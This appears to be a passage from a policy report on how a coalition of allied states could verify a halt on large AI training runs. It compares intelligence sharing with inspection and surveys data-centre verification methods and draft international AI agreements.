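Leaks can take years or decades. The missing uranium stayed secret for about eight years. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the Dimona plant, revealed it to a British newspaper in 1986, about two decades after its completion. The devices that Israel assembled in 1967 became known only in 2017. An equally well-hidden deception that began in 2005 might still be secret.

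The record also underrepresents compliance. Historians have little to write about when allies keep their promises, or when allies consider cheating but decide that inspectors would catch them. Thousands of routine visits to European fuel plants have received less attention than one fake control room. The written sources are also mostly American, and they cover what American officials suspected better than what the other government was hiding. Burr notes that South Korean records of Park's decision may not exist, and that the CIA was still withholding its main report of January 1975 on the programme.

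## What Five Eyes intelligence sharing can and cannot replace

French diplomats helped to expose South Korea's plans for a bomb, and a CIA informant exposed Taiwan's last attempt to build one. A halt coalition might therefore hope to police itself mainly by pooling intelligence. The obvious model is the Five Eyes, whose members have shared intercepted communications for decades. Their ministers already discuss AI, and the Home Office's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) has a section on AI and national security. However, the five countries built their partnership to watch the rest of the world rather than each other, as members of a halt coalition would have to do.

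### The 1946 agreement

Britain and the United States signed the UKUSA agreement in March 1946 and published the text only in 2010. They extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The NSA, or National Security Agency, intercepts and decodes foreign communications for the United States, and GCHQ does the same for Britain. A draft revision of October 1956, declassified in the same file as LSIB's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), made as few changes to the original as possible and shows how the sharing works. (LSIB was the London Signal Intelligence Board, the British party to the agreement.)

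By default, each side gives the other the messages it intercepts, its decryptions and translations, and what it knows about how foreign states organise their communications. It does this "continuously, currently, and without request", so neither side has to know what to ask for. A halt coalition would need the same rule, because a member cannot ask about a data centre it does not know exists.

A partner needs the other's consent to withhold a product, such as a decoded message. To withhold a method, it only has to notify the other and describe the method in as much detail as it thinks necessary. The two governments adopted a similar escape clause for military information in 1950. The U.S. State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* promises a "full and frank interchange", but lets either government exclude any newly developed field by telling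 the other. Advanced AI would surely count as such a field. Congress had gone further in August 1946, five months after the UKUSA signing, by passing a law that ended cooperation with Britain on nuclear weapons. Cooperation did not resume until 1958, even though British scientists had helped to build the first bombs.

Neither the United States nor Britain could reveal the agreement to a third party, or work with one on intercepted communications, without the other's approval. Canada, Australia and New Zealand were neither full parties nor third parties, but each partner still needed the other's consent to pass them anything the other had produced. In a halt coalition of ten, a rule like this would let whichever member found a secret data centre decide which of the others heard about it.

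Nothing in the declassified text lets one partner inspect another. The closest provision is a clause on liaison officers, who normally have "unrestricted access" to the parts of the other side's agencies that produce signals intelligence, except where those parts hold information the partners do not exchange. An American officer could walk around much of GCHQ, but had no right to enter a British laboratory or check anything British ministers had said. Censors have blacked out parts of the appendices, which could contain an inspection right, though one would be odd in an agreement about foreign communications. Either side can end the arrangement at any time by giving notice.

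### Whether the partners spy on each other

The declassified agreement contains no promise by the partners not to spy on one another, though many people believe it does. AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* described it as a secret deal to that effect when it came out. The partners agreed to share foreign communications, and they defined a "foreign country" as any country except the United States and the members of the Commonwealth. They therefore did not agree to share what they intercepted from each other. The text does not address whether either could intercept the other's messages for its own use.

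In November 2013 the Guardian reported on a draft NSA directive from 2005, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The draft described a common understanding that the American and British governments would not target each other's citizens, but added that each reserved the right to do so when its national interest required. It also set out how NSA staff could seek permission to target people in a partner country without telling that country, or after it had refused to cooperate. The directive was only a draft, and it is unclear how often anyone used the procedure. Another leaked document, from 2007, recorded that Britain had agreed to let the NSA keep and analyse data it had incidentally collected on Britons.

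The promise not to spy therefore seems to be a working understanding between agencies, with an exception that each side interprets for itself. No court could enforce it. After reports in 2013 that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, Germany asked for a formal agreement but did not get one. President Barack Obama said in February 2014 that the United States had no such agreement with any country.

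If allies already collect intelligence on each other, some members of a halt coalition may have evidence about the others' data centres from the first day, but getting them to disclose it would be difficult.

### When governments stop sharing

Governments often cut back intelligence sharing for reasons unrelated to the quality of the intelligence. In 1985 New Zealand refused entry to an American warship that might have been carrying nuclear weapons. The United States responded by giving New Zealand less intelligence and reportedly took more than twenty years to restore full sharing, although New Zealand remained in the Five Eyes throughout.

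The United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in early March 2025, days after President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy argued on camera at the White House. Ukraine also lost access to commercial satellite images provided through a US government programme. Sharing resumed about a week later, once Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) raised the possibility of a repeat in October 2026.

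CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. American forces had begun destroying such boats, and British officials reportedly thought the strikes were illegal and wanted no part in them. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, disputed the report, and the British government would not confirm it. If it is true, one of America's closest intelligence partners withheld information because it objected to how the United States would use it. Members of a halt coalition might do the same if they feared that a tip about a secret data centre would lead to sabotage or an attack.

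South Korea is the clearest case from 2026. In March its unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said publicly that North Korea had a uranium enrichment plant at Kusong, which neither Seoul nor Washington had officially acknowledged. Washington treated this as a leak of shared intelligence. *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains* (Teo, 2026) reports that Washington told Seoul in early April that it would restrict satellite-derived intelligence, and that in June it had South Korea's spy agency excluded from a meeting with Japan on North Korean cyber threats. The agency insists that cooperation has continued on missiles, conventional forces and much else. A professor interviewed in *Experts see no quick fix for Korea-US intelligence rift* (Park, 2026) attributed the dispute to American distrust of particular people, including the agency's chief. By 4 December Seoul expected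 intelligence sharing to return fully to normal, according to *Seoul expect US intelligence sharing to ‘fully normalize’* (Ji, 2026).

By then the South Korean restrictions had lasted eight months, long enough for a cheater with about 60,000 H100s to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. A coalition that depended on one member's satellites would be unlikely to notice such a run if that member had stopped sharing its images.

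Sharing can also shrink without announcement. In November 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, restricted military contacts with Canada in a classified memo. The Pentagon said that intelligence sharing would not be affected. But an official from a Five Eyes country told The Washington Post that although nothing had formally changed, American officials had shared less over the past year "across a number of platforms" (*In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship*, 2026). A partner on the receiving end can't easily prove this because it doesn't know what it is missing, whereas an inspector who is refused entry to a site knows that access was denied.

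Treaty inspections in South America, at least, have proved steadier than intelligence sharing. ABACC's inspectors kept working in 2026 while Argentina and Brazil quarrelled. One reason may be that a government can't stop inspections without breaking a public obligation, but it can share less intelligence just by telling its own officials to be careful.

America's partners have noticed how much they depend on its intelligence, and the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a trend among them toward greater autonomy in this area. This would benefit a halt coalition, because satellite intelligence is harder to cut off when several countries have their own satellites.

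### What satellites reveal about a data centre

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows what outsiders can learn from the air. It estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and has cost $6.4 billion.

Satellite images show land clearing in October 2023, and the first building was operating by June 2025, so anyone watching had twenty months' notice. Only two of the campus's three zones have the heavy cooling that AI chips need. To judge whether a building is running, the analysts check whether its cooling tower fans are spinning. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. In May, partly because cars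 were parked outside, they concluded that Building 4 was operating.

They then estimated electrical power from the cooling equipment, and computing capacity from the electrical power. The second step required more assumptions. They had to assume which Huawei chips were inside, and they relied on a reported figure of about 76 per cent for the share of racks in the area that were occupied. If every rack were full, the campus would have about a third more computing power than they estimate.

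Horinger was also an easy target because nobody was hiding it. Construction began with an official ceremony, and a local government notice helped the analysts date the completion of Building 2. A state building an undeclared data centre would hold no public ceremony, and it would probably avoid large rows of cooling towers, for instance by putting the chips in an existing factory or spreading them across many sites.

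A small site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 8 megawatts, based on the ratio of power to computing that Epoch AI gives for Amazon's site at New Carlisle. That is normal for a factory or an ordinary data centre. As an invented example, suppose a country has 2,000 buildings that use about that much power, and 20 of them secretly contain AI chips. If analysts using satellite images and electricity records flagged 90 per cent of the secret sites and 5 per cent of the others, they would flag 117 buildings, of which only 18 would contain the chips. This is why remote detection produces a list of places to visit more readily than proof.

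Chip supply provides a separate check. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which few companies make, so analysts can estimate an upper limit on a country's chip production from its memory supply. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its 2028 domestic supply of this memory, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. A coalition could compare such estimates with the chips its members had declared, though a gap would not show where the missing chips were.

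Neither method shows what the chips are doing. Horinger could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months if all its chips worked on it together, but from above this would probably look much like answering customers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring suppliers to know their customers.

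Intercepted messages and informants can reveal what a facility is used for. An engineer might complain to a colleague about a failed training run, or tell a foreign diplomat what the building is for. Among allies, though, this kind of intelligence is the most embarrassing to have.

### Admitting to spying on friends

A member that shows its partners an intercepted message reveals that it has been listening to an ally's officials or companies, whereas a satellite photograph reveals only that it has a satellite, which they already knew. After reports in 2013 that the United States had monitored Angela Merkel's phone, she said that spying among friends was unacceptable, and the argument from then on was about American conduct. A government accused of breaking an AI halt would likewise have good reason to turn the argument to its accuser's spying.

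An agency that found a secret training run by tapping an ally's cables might advise its government to say nothing and keep listening. That silence could lower the chance of a response (r in the deterrence condition) even as better intelligence raised the chance of detection.

The United States and the Soviet Union solved part of this problem in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each agreed to use national technical means, such as satellites, to check compliance, and not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal anything from them. A halt coalition could adopt a similar clause, making it a normal part of the agreement to photograph a partner's data centres. A duty not to conceal would also help, because camouflaging a cooling tower would then be a violation in itself.

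Wiretaps would still not be acceptable evidence. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which has never entered into force, sensibly lets a state base an inspection request on technical evidence gathered consistently with international law, but not on reports from spies. A halt coalition with the same rule would lose some of its best evidence, at least officially. In practice, a government that learned of a site from an informant could point a satellite at the building and submit the picture.

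UKUSA bars either partner from passing intercepted information to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other partner has agreed in that instance. A coalition would also need this rule, because intelligence about a partner's data centres would be valuable to competing AI companies.

### Giving secrets to a secretariat

If members will not confront one another directly, they could pass what they know to the coalition's inspectorate. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that states often want to expose violations but keep quiet for fear of revealing how they found out, and that an international body can help if it can use secrets without spreading them. Using data on intelligence that states disclosed to the IAEA, they found that states shared more after the agency improved its protection of secrets, and that the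 number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Some of that fall may have had other causes, because the agency made many of these changes after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret programme, when inspections were becoming stricter in general.

The IAEA's experience shows both the value and the danger of such tips. In February 1993 its board looked at American satellite photographs of sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The agency had already found discrepancies in North Korea's accounts and demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused, which was itself informative. Ten years later, the United States gave the IAEA documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and the agency's staff established that they were forgeries. A coalition's inspectorate would need staff who could tell sound intelligence from false, and a rule that a tip can start an inspection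 but never count as a finding.

The same rule would let the inspectorate keep tips secret and still send every finding to all members at once. Only a few cleared staff, none of them from the suspected country, would see the tip, and the members would receive only what the inspectors had seen for themselves. The staff would have to be very discreet. South Korea lost access to American satellite intelligence after a minister named a town, and an inspectorate that leaked could expect its suppliers to withhold intelligence too.

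Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement gives well-informed states subtle influence, because they choose which violations to report to the inspectorate. In a halt coalition, the United States would supply much of the intelligence, but presumably little about itself. Its partners could partly make up for this with commercial images, building permits and press reports, which are plentiful for American civilian sites but much scarcer for military ones.

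They could also analyse the images together. The Defence Signals Branch in Melbourne is a precedent. The 1955 appendix in the LSIB file, part of the UKUSA papers, describes it as a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation with an integrated staff. If analysts from several countries saw the same raw images, no single government could quietly leave some out. A government could still refuse to supply images, so the centre would need to buy some of its own.

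Acting on a tip can give away the source. If inspectors arrive at a warehouse that no member has declared, its owner will start looking for the informant. The inspectorate could protect the source by mixing such visits with random ones. If it visited 50 undeclared buildings a year and only two or three of the visits followed a tip, a cheater would learn very little from being visited. To do this, inspectors would need the right to enter undeclared buildings, which goes well beyond anything the Five Eyes have granted one another.

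## What inspectors could verify in an ally's data centre without learning its secrets

Suppose the members of a halt coalition go further than the Five Eyes and give one another's inspectors the right to enter declared data centres. Six inspectors from two member states arrive at a site in a third. The operator has declared 100,000 H100 chips, all used to answer customers' questions with existing models. The inspectors want to know whether any chips have been training a forbidden model, and the operator wants to keep them from learning how its models work or what its customers typed.

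Engineers have mostly designed tools for such a visit with rivals in mind, usually the United States and China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices on the network cables, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. The first three might give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect states could get round them until engineers make much more progress.

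Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, which should help allies more than rivals.

### Counting the chips

An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so the site has about 12,500 servers. If opening one and reading its serial numbers took ten minutes, six inspectors would need more than eight working weeks to check them all. They could instead count the racks and open 300 randomly chosen servers, which would take about a day. If 1 per cent of the servers differed from the declaration, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent.

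Inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with the supplier's sales records and with the list from the previous visit. This would show the number and type of chips at the site, but not what they had been used for. Scher and Thiergart think servers around the world might one day locate chips by timing their replies. This would reveal only the chips' approximate location, and nobody would have to enter the building, but the chips would need better protection against tampering.

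Counting the chips would reveal the site's exact capacity and its suppliers. Inspectors would also see the cooling and the cabling, which shows how well the chips can work together. The loss of secrecy would be modest for a commercial site full of standard chips, because outsiders can already estimate its capacity from satellite images. It would be greater for a company testing an unannounced chip of its own. The operator could screen off some equipment, as Brazil did at Resende, but not the chips being counted.

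### Comparing the declared work with power and traffic

A chip training a model repeats a cycle of calculating and updating, so it draws current in a different pattern from a chip answering questions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a monitor could use this difference. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded the current while the chip was idle or doing permitted work. The monitor raised an alarm whenever the current stopped resembling those recordings.

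On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson had given it no examples of training beforehand.

Two other groups had taken the opposite approach in 2026 and used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training. Kimpson reports that the two programs were 97 and 98 per cent accurate, but that each caught less than half of the training under at least one disguise that was not in its examples. One group brought detection back to at least 98 per cent with a second test.

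Kimpson's results are encouraging, but they come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The experiment also didn't test disguises designed to fool the monitor. If each of 100,000 chips produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Still, somebody would have to test the method on a whole cluster before a treaty relied on it.

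The method also requires an honest recording of permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the recording is wrong, the monitor can miss training without any sign that it has done so. Scher and Thiergart had expected power measurements to be hard to use against a determined state, but thought temporary access to the operator's code might make them workable. Allies could grant that access more easily than rivals. But inspectors would learn how busy the site is at every hour, which a competitor could use to estimate the operator's sales.

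Network traffic is more sensitive, because it contains customers' questions and sometimes the models themselves. Engineers therefore propose giving inspectors only hashes, which are short strings calculated from the data. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long document from its hash. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash, so an operator that has handed one over cannot later substitute different data without the inspectors noticing.

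*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway for data centres with 100,000 chips or more. The gateway would hash all data entering or leaving the site and scrub the parts of each message that could carry hidden information. This should make it very hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out unrecorded, though it would not directly stop the computation.

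Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler measure for sites that only answer questions. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text, but not the huge volume of intermediate results that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and switches, so they would learn almost nothing about the work done there. However, the operator could no longer use the whole site for a large permitted job.

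### Re-running a sample of the work

The most complete plan for checking the logs is by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies risks from advanced AI. A single customer's question would pass through the system like this:

1. The question enters the site, and the answer leaves it, over a cable fitted with a network tap, a device that copies passing data.
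2. The tap hashes the data without interpreting it and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator receives an identical copy of what the tap sends, so it can check that nothing else is going out.
3. The operator stores the original data, with a log of what each group of hashes represents.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the site.
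5. Those computers confirm that the data match the hashes, run the logged model on the same question again and compare the answers.
6. If everything agrees, the inspectors learn only that it does. If something is wrong, they receive the hashes of the suspicious data.

If rerunning a request on the declared model gives the recorded answer, the match shows that this model produced it. The second run has to reproduce the first exactly, which is difficult because computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. Cankaya's solution has the operator log the type of chip, the exact model weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together.

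Inspectors would need to re-run few of the logged jobs. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if only one record in a thousand was false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the site. If a site logged a billion jobs in a month, each taking 10¹⁷ FLOP, one server with eight H100s running at normal speed could repeat 3,200 of them in a little over a day. The 96 per cent figure assumes that every check of a false record exposes it, so the real chance would be somewhat lower.

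Harack and colleagues would do the re-running in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. One shared building is easier to guard than a secure room at every site, but operators would have to send their models and customer data there, possibly to another country. In Cankaya's plan the data never leave the site, even in encrypted form, so companies would probably prefer the secure room.

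Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. An American system called CIVET measured a warhead's radiation but showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed, because the full measurements would have revealed its design. CIVET's builders used simple hardware that both sides could examine. Re-running a large AI model takes powerful chips that nobody can examine completely, so Cankaya proposes using at least three sets of computers from different supply chains. The operator would trust one, the inspectors another and a third party the last, and no result would leave the room unless all of them agreed.

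When a re-run doesn't match the log, the log may be false or a chip may have made an error. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate until they know which it was, but leaves the details open. This could be the most important part of the design for allies, because a lenient inspector could blame almost any mismatch on faulty equipment.

### Leaving seals and monitors behind

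These checks would be of limited use if monitoring stopped when the inspectors left, so they would leave their equipment in place, seal the taps and power sensors, and point cameras at the doors and cables. Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of who enters the building, which machines they touch and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. The sensors would send inspectors only an alarm. Inspectors would return at random times to examine the seals and the simpler components.

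Inspectors might also want proof that a machine holds nothing it shouldn't. They could fill its memory with random data and then ask for pieces of that data back, since a full memory has no room for anything else. *Memory Wipes*, from the British engineering firm Amodo, reports the first experiments, on Nvidia H200s. Amodo estimates that wiping the newer GB200 would take about 24 hours, or about 43 minutes if inspectors ignored its disks. Few operators would accept frequent full wipes if each one stopped work for a day.

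Monitoring devices expose different information than a visit does. Camera recordings show who works at the site and when, which could identify intelligence officers or reveal that the armed forces had started a large project.

| Step | What it can show | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | The declared chips are there | Capacity, suppliers and layout |
| Measure power | The chips' activity resembles permitted work | How busy the site is, hour by hour |
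| Hash the traffic | The operator has not changed its records since | Roughly how much data crosses the boundary |
| Re-run a sample | The logged model did the logged work | Whether the sample passed |
| Seal and monitor | Nobody has moved chips or altered the equipment | Who comes and goes |

### What a 1 per cent gap is worth

Inspectors could balance a data centre's accounts much as Euratom's inspectors balance a nuclear plant's, by comparing the chip-hours available with the chip-hours that the records explain. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and 40 per cent use, the site's 100,000 chips perform this much in 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds:

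100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

If the records cover 99 per cent of this computation, about 10²⁴ FLOP are unaccounted for, which is as much as 1,000 chips would perform in the whole month.

How much the gap matters depends on the limit. The EU's AI Act, which is a law and not a halt agreement, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

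| Limit on one training run | Share of it covered by the month's gap | Time for such gaps to add up to a full run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (the size of Grok 4) | 0.2 per cent | About 40 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 per cent | About ten months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 per cent | One month |

Inspectors could tolerate untidy records at one site if the limit were near the size of today's largest training runs, but with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a one-month gap in one site's records could hide an entire prohibited run.

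The nuclear equivalent of the gap is material unaccounted for. The IAEA expects a typical error of about 0.3 per cent when a uranium fuel factory balances its accounts, and about 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss, with false alarms in only 5 per cent of honest periods, the loss must be at least about 3.3 times the typical error. To notice 10²⁴ missing FLOP in a month that reliably, they would need accounts with a typical error of about 0.3 per cent, as at the fuel factory. With a typical error of about 1 per cent, as at the plutonium plant, they could reliably notice only losses of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

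Converting chip-hours into FLOP is the weak point in accounting for compute. If the chips ran at between 38 and 42 per cent of their maximum, the month's total would be uncertain by 5 per cent either way, far more than the 1 per cent gap. Inspectors should therefore balance the accounts in chip-hours and convert only the unexplained hours, at the highest rate the chips could have reached. At the full 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the gap would come to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best efficiency a cluster could achieve among the engineering problems still to be solved.

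False alarms would be a nuisance here too. If a coalition had 50 such sites and balanced their accounts monthly, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 30 false alarms a year. After explaining away the first 29, allied inspectors might not examine the next alarm carefully.

Balanced accounts show that every chip-hour has an explanation, but inspectors have to re-run samples of the work to learn whether the explanations are true. If all entries were the same size and 1 per cent of the month's work was falsely recorded, 300 random re-runs would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry.

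Cankaya doubts that totals of this kind are enough to guard against secret AI development and wants evidence that can identify every job, partly because the system is also meant to check other rules, such as a ban on using approved models for fraud. A coalition that banned only large training runs could manage with less detailed evidence, at least while its limit was high.

### What engineers have built so far

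Much of the equipment exists only as a design or a small experiment.

| Tool | Stage in late 2026 | Test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | In use at nuclear plants | Decades of inspections |
| Power monitoring | Laboratory experiment | One H200 |
| Network gateway that sends only hashes | Design | None of the complete device |
| Exact re-running of logged work | Proof of concept | A model with 4 billion parameters |
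| Memory wiping | First experiments | H200s |
| Secure room or neutral data centre | Proposal | None |

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration gateway in a few months. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the world's stock of existing chips.

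A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could eventually make the secure room unnecessary. It lets an operator prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without showing anyone the model. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one older Nvidia chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words. At that speed, one chip would take a month to produce 3,200 proofs. Thirty chips could produce them in a day, which is affordable, but leading models are much larger.

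The field is small. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, published in TIME in August, describes a small group of engineers working on the technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says that the firm is building a pilot on one rack of H200s that combines network taps with re-running. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates servers with H100s on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which is valuable because most claims in the field come from the people who build the equipment. Amodo's head, writing as tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, admits to "talking our own book", meaning that the firm stands to gain from what the piece recommends.

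David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites until new tools let them switch the data centres on again. David is not an expert, but this fits the state of the equipment. Allies may be able to keep their data centres running under resident inspectors and accept weaker proof until better equipment arrives.

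### What friends could relax

Cankaya assumes that the operator is a government working with all its companies to cheat, and that the inspectors' government is trying to steal everything it can. Much of the design's complexity comes from these assumptions, and allies could do without some of it.

Cankaya treats inspectors as a possible source of leaks and suggests teams of people with varied backgrounds who watch one another. Many allies already recognise each other's security clearances, so a coalition could let cleared inspectors read the operator's logs on a screen at the site, without taking copies. Inspectors could also question the engineers and supervise the recording that power monitoring relies on, to make sure it is honest. This would give the coalition useful evidence years before the secure rooms are ready. The inspectors would still learn some commercial secrets, so the coalition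 might bar them from working for a competitor for a few years, and borrowing inspectors from industry, as ABACC does, would be risky.

Allies might also agree to share one set of computers that they had bought and tested together, instead of the three separate sets that make sense when nobody trusts anybody else's chips. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of the whole system below 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 per cent. For a site like New Carlisle, which cost some $35 billion, even 1 per cent could mean up to $350 million. If nine other members each insisted on their own taps and sensors, the bill could reach $3 billion, so peer inspectors would have a strong reason to share.

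But shared equipment would often be American. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed calculation on data that neither can read. Harack and colleagues see it as the faster of two routes to verification, because the hardware is already in use. It would suit American inspectors at a British site, but British inspectors at an American site would be relying on an American company's security feature to detect cheating by the United States. Cankaya thinks states in a hostile setting would be unlikely to trust a supplier to resist pressure from its own government. Allies might, but they would be wise to keep some independent equipment for inspecting the member they most need to watch.

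### What friends could not relax

Model weights would need nearly as much protection among allies as among rivals. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would fit on a portable drive, and anyone who copied them would have the finished model without paying to train it. An inspectorate that holds only hashes would also give outsiders little to steal, so a coalition has good reason to keep that part of the rivals' design.

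The secure room needs especially strict protection because the inspectors' own computers process weights and customer data there. Cankaya accepts that a little information might leak from an ordinary server hall unnoticed, since a cheater would need much more than that for a large project. In the secure room, even a few leaked bits could matter. The room could be as small as three racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

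Neither the operator nor the government has the right to give away customer data, which include medical questions, legal advice and the plans of companies in countries outside the coalition. Privacy laws would restrict what an operator could show even an ally's officials. Inspectors checking a limit on training have little need to read the data, so an automatic verdict on each sample should be enough.

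Military work is harder to protect because even its existence or timing may be secret. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. This is cheap to do before a site is built but very expensive afterwards. They also call for research on data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. Inspectors might then examine a container and its chips without knowing where it would operate. Until somebody shows that this works, a coalition could count the chips its members' armed forces declare, but it would mostly have to take their word for what the chips do.

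## How published plans for AI agreements assign inspection, and what governments might accept

Engineers have barely begun to build the equipment for checking a data centre, but several groups have drafted agreements that say who would use it. The drafts differ on whether to begin with allies or rivals, and most would give a small member little power to act against a large one.

### Four plans and five questions

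The most detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes rivals from the start. It is a complete draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that would put the United States and China in charge. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require states to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and keep it in a monitored building.

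Under one plan, middle powers would start an agreement without either superpower. These are countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan, which could not win an AI race alone but have influence together. The agreement would take effect once members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would then restrict trade in AI hardware and services with non-members, and tighten the restrictions until a superpower was better off joining. The plan mostly covers how to apply this pressure, and would take its inspection rules from drafts like MIRI's.

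Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper posted in July 2025, starts with allies. It proposes four institutions:

1. National rules on large training runs.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell advanced chips only to states the agency had certified.
4. A joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models.

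The joint project shows that Belfield wants safer development and not a halt, though a halt coalition could use the same agency.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at the Alva Myrdal Centre counted treaty clauses, then proposed a new permanent inspectorate. It would have three layers: a network that monitors power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, then site visits, then a right of challenge that unusual computing activity would trigger automatically. They do not address whether the United States and China would agree to it.

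| | US–China draft | Middle-power plan | Allied agency | Three-layer inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs inspectors | A joint technical body, and the American and Chinese governments | As in the US–China draft | The agency | A new permanent organisation |
| Who may demand a visit | Any member, if Washington and Beijing both agree | As in the US–China draft | The agency, after years of lighter checks | Any member, or an automatic alarm |
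| Who judges | Washington and Beijing together | Members, against red lines set in advance | The agency | Left open |
| What follows a violation | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | Trade penalties, up to complete isolation | No more advanced chips | Left open |
| Military compute | Covered, with less access for foreigners | As in the US–China draft | No separate rule | No separate rule |

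None of the four plans includes an outside inspectorate. The US–China draft hardly needs one, because the country most likely to distrust the inspections would already be a member. Belfield's agency would probably not include China, so China could call its work self-inspection, as critics once did with Euratom's.

Whoever employs the inspectors will have trouble matching industry salaries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' salaries at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. A coalition could afford to compete for some of these engineers, though governments might find it awkward to pay an inspector more than a president. Two hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, far less than the $35 billion cost of the site at New Carlisle.

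### What the US–China draft asks of everyone else

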